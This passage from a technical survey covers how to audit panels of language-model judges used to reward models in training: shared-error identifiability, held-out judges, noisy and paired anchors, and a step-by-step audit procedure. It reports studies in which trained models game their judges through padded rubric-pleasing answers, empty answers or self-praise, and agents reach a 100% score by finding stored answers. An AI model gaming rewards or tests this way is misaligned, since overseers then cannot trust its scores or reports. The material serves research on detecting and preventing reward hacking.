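No other statistic of the scores can fill this gap, as Afrin and Shihab prove in a few lines. Start from the earlier formula for a judge's score, $r_j = q + b_j + e_j$, and take any function $h$ of the prompt and answer that averages zero over the candidates for each prompt. Add it to quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h.$$

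The new quality and errors give the same scores, because $q' + b_j + e_j' = r_j$, but the panel's mean error has changed by $-h$. The same scores are therefore compatible with different shared errors.

If every judge scores long answers two points higher than short ones, the long answers may really be two points better, or they may be no better and every judge may be overrating them. Disagreement, correlations between judges, rankings and trends during training would be identical in both cases, since they all depend only on the scores. But training a model to write longer answers would help only if long answers really are better.

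Separating the two cases requires outside evidence or an assumption. CARE, for instance, assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the scores.

### Held-out judges

A held-out judge scores the outputs but plays no part in selecting them or training the model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family. Every 20 training steps, this judge and the training judge score the same outputs against the same criteria. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. They treat the stronger judge's scores as the best available estimate of quality, not as the truth.

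Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what this method can detect and what it can miss. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A single judge rewarded each answer by checking it against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Three frontier models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. At each check, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected.

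With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Results on an outside medical benchmark agreed with the held-out panel's. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

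However, the rubric was a source of error that the held-out panel shared with the training judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The judges without a rubric could also be wrong, but different models that all follow the same instructions can share an error that comes from those instructions.

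A held-out judge is more useful if it reaches its verdict in a different way from the panel. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) compared a judge that rates how plausible an answer looks with one that first solves the problem without seeing the answer. When a small model trained against the plausibility judge, the share of wrong answers that this judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%. When the model trained against the solving judge, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The experiment ran for only two rounds of training, and the method needs a judge that can solve the problem. It would also fail on any mistake that the judge and the trained model both make, and Kim and colleagues found that such mistakes are common.

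A held-out judge of the same kind as the panel may just have the same errors. Neural translation metrics, for example, overrated translations selected using other neural metrics.

### One noisy anchor

An anchor is an outside measure of quality, such as an exact checker or a human rating. Even exact checkers make some mistakes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared their mathematics checker with a hand audit of 200 answers and found five disagreements, all over correct answers in the wrong format. *EvilGenie* (2025), which studies programming agents that cheat, notes that hidden software tests can leave parts of a program's behaviour unchecked. But on clearly specified problems, no outright cheat passed all the hidden tests, so they work as a first filter that takes little effort to run.

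Noise in an anchor creates a false impression of shared error. If a human rater marks an answer one point too low, every judge appears to overrate it by one point. More generally, let the anchor be $\tilde q = q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is independent noise with variance $\tau^2$. Subtracting the anchor from a judge's score leaves

$$r_j - \tilde q = b_j + e_j - \eta.$$

Every judge's measured error contains the same $-\eta$, which adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and covariance of those errors. Disagreement between judges does not change, because $\eta$ cancels in the difference between any two judges' errors.

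For the earlier panel of four judges with an error correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the mean error is 0.625. An anchor with a noise variance of 0.5 raises the measured variance to 1.125 and the apparent correlation to 0.67. The effective number of judges then seems to be 1.3 instead of 1.6. A team that relied on this anchor might attribute its human raters' errors to the panel.

### Two anchors

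A second anchor can remove the effect. Let $\bar e$ be the panel's mean error, and let the two anchors have errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Instead of calculating the variance of the panel's error against one anchor, one calculates the covariance of its errors against both:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\ \bar e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\eta_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\eta_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2).$$

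If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, the last three terms are zero and only the true variance remains. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation with a true variance of 0.625. As they increased the anchor noise from 0 to 1, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the estimate from two anchors stayed at 0.62.

The independence condition is essential. Suppose both anchors are language models that share the panel's bias exactly, so that $\eta_1 = \eta_2 = c$. With a shared variance of 0.5, the formula gives $0.625 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.125$. The estimate omits the shared error, so the audit makes the panel look much safer than it is. An exact checker and a human rating make a better pair because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

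Real anchors may not meet this condition. Afrin and Shihab compared two anchors, both held-out reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral. Their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two anchors that measure the same quality with independent noise should correlate positively, so at least one was not measuring it that way on the open-ended prompts.

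The measured regret also depended on the choice of anchor. On mathematics, it was 3.8 with one anchor and 6.1 with the other, and on open-ended prompts it was 4.0 and 7.3. Choosing anchors from different model families therefore doesn't guarantee a usable pair. Afrin and Shihab say that only their simulation confirms the two-anchor formula.

### A certificate that needed 100,000 pairs

Afrin and Shihab also turned the two-anchor method into a statistical certificate, an upper limit on regret that holds with a stated probability. It works as follows:

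1. Fix the aggregation rule on separate data.
2. Draw two answers to each of $m$ new prompts. For each answer, subtract each anchor's score from the panel's.
3. For each anchor, take the difference between the two answers' results. This removes the prompt's offset. Call the differences $\Delta_i^{(1)}$ and $\Delta_i^{(2)}$.
4. Estimate the error variance as $\hat v = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_i \Delta_i^{(1)}\Delta_i^{(2)}$.
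5. Add an allowance for chance, $C_1C_2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the largest possible sizes of the differences and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error.
6. Use the total in a bound on the largest error among K candidates.

The certificate was tested on school mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers, using an exact checker and a held-out reward model as anchors. All scores ran from 0 to 1, so $C_1$ and $C_2$ were both 2. At a 2.5% risk, the allowance was 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017. For all 855 combinations of panel, rule and K, the certificate limited regret to 1, which no panel can exceed on that scale. The certificate was therefore valid but uninformative. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the variance estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

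A team with an exact checker can learn more by checking the panel's winners. In the same study, 120 test prompts were enough to estimate that 10% of the answers chosen by the plain mean were right, with an interval from 5% to 16%. This figure shows how good the selected answers are, but it is an average for one generator and one value of K and may not hold for a larger search.

### Known tricks and training logs

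Teams can also test for known tricks before training starts. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, with one of seven judges as the only source of reward. They studied 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer that judges sometimes accept. For each kind, they multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product its exposure. In all 12 of the main runs where gaming developed, the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. The trick with the highest acceptance rate took hold first in only six.

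A judge's general accuracy did not reliably predict whether the model would exploit it. The more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the other in one. This differs from the earlier finding that judges with a higher AUC were harder to fool, but those judges had missed ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions, which a normal calibration set contains. Empty answers, the exploit here, are so rare that such a set will hardly test for them. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 among nearly 175,000 of the model's natural answers, so they had to plant them in its fine-tuning data. They did not test panels, where the panel's acceptance rate would replace the single judge's.

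Training logs can reveal tricks that nobody listed in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an output had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. Because they knew the bonus, they could tell when gaming began, which was between steps 68 and 478 in the six runs where it occurred. They then gave several detectors only the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores. The best detector was a language-model agent that compared early outputs with late ones, and its estimates of when gaming began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

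The agent read the outputs and had its own idea of a good answer, so it could detect a bias that no statistic of the scores would reveal. It could still miss a bias it shared with the judge. Because all six runs contained gaming, they do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They have the trained model write answers with the rubric provided, then measure how much less probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without being given it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the held-out panel's score peaked. But the gap measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it cannot detect a fault in the rubric.

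### Rule-based checks in production

Faults outside the judges can also make a score wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports eleven kinds of failure from several months of automated prompt tuning for contract review, compliance and code assessment. They fall into four classes, and the table gives an example of each.

| Source of the failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | The judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, and an expert gave it 1 because it would run out of memory. |
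| Scoring program | A broken prompt produced unreadable verdicts. The program replaced them with a mark of 3, which was closer to the human marks on average, so the broken prompt won. |
| Labels | An import error marked some contract breaches as compliant. The optimiser then deleted correct rules from the prompt to match the labels. |
| Reward hacking | Agents found stored answers and scored 100%. Without access to them, they scored 68%. |

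The label error is a warning about anchors, because an optimiser will follow a wrong label as readily as a wrong verdict.

Wahi responded by giving fixed rules authority over the language models. Before a prompt change takes effect, a program limits the number of edits and checks that the prompt still produces output in the right format. A language-model reviewer cannot overrule the program if it rejects the change. Each test suite also contains a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. The optimiser never sees the held-out cases, and the program that runs the tests reports only their overall pass rate.

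Over about 50 rounds of tuning, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that had passed the fixed rules and the reviewer but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests was therefore at least as important as inspecting the changes. Wahi didn't run a comparison without the checks and used models from a single family, so we can tell from the log that the checks stopped some bad changes, but not how much they improved the final system.

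A gain on held-out cases does not rule out gaming if the same judge also marks the training cases, because a trick that fools it will work on both sets. Similar gains on both show only that the prompt has not memorised its training cases. In Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones, but the second gain amounts to two cases, so it is weak evidence even of that.

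### A procedure for auditing a panel

The steps below combine these checks for a panel with reliability weights. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, so each step includes a note on how much of it rests on evidence and how much on inference.

1. Divide the labelled prompts into three sets: one for fitting the weights, one for certification (estimating the panel's error and setting alarm levels) and one for the final test. Afrin and Shihab used 120, 80 and 120 prompts. There is evidence for keeping the sets apart: Wahi tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it matched 80% of the reference marks, but it matched only 52% on the full set of 54.

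2. Before optimisation, measure each judge's reliability within prompts, and test the panel on known tricks. Landesberg's results support measuring within prompts, and Lyu and colleagues' support testing for tricks with single judges. Extending the test to panels is an inference.

3. Choose an anchor, and add a held-out judge that works differently from the panel and does not use its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show why the rubric matters. Two anchors are better if there is good reason to think their errors are independent, but the evidence for that method comes from simulation.

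4. At regular intervals, label outputs from the current model or prompt, including both the panel's winners and a random sample. Experiments with single judges show that reliability measured at the start soon goes out of date. Sampling both groups is an inference: the winners show how much the panel overrates its choices, and the random sample shows whether choosing them still helps.

5. Plot the panel's score, the anchor's score and each judge's reliability against optimisation pressure. For best-of-K selection, use the first 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers from one batch, as Afrin and Shihab did, so that differences between values of K do not come from separate draws. For training, plot against steps or KL divergence. Such curves have exposed gaming of single judges and reward models, but their use for setting reliability weights is untested.

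6. Fix a stopping rule in advance and base it on the anchor. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, although the held-out panel's score had peaked much earlier. One reasonable rule is to stop when the anchor's score has fallen clearly below its best value at two checks in a row, and then return to the best version. Lyu and colleagues also required two checks in a row before they counted a trick as exploited, but the rule itself is an inference. If each check labels 200 new outputs and about half are right, a fall of less than ten points could be chance. Using the same prompts each time reduces this noise, provided that they stay out of training.

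7. Use the final test set once, to compare the chosen version with the starting model and with the result of an equally weighted panel. This step is an inference from the optimiser's curse, which tends to make the chosen version's earlier scores too high.
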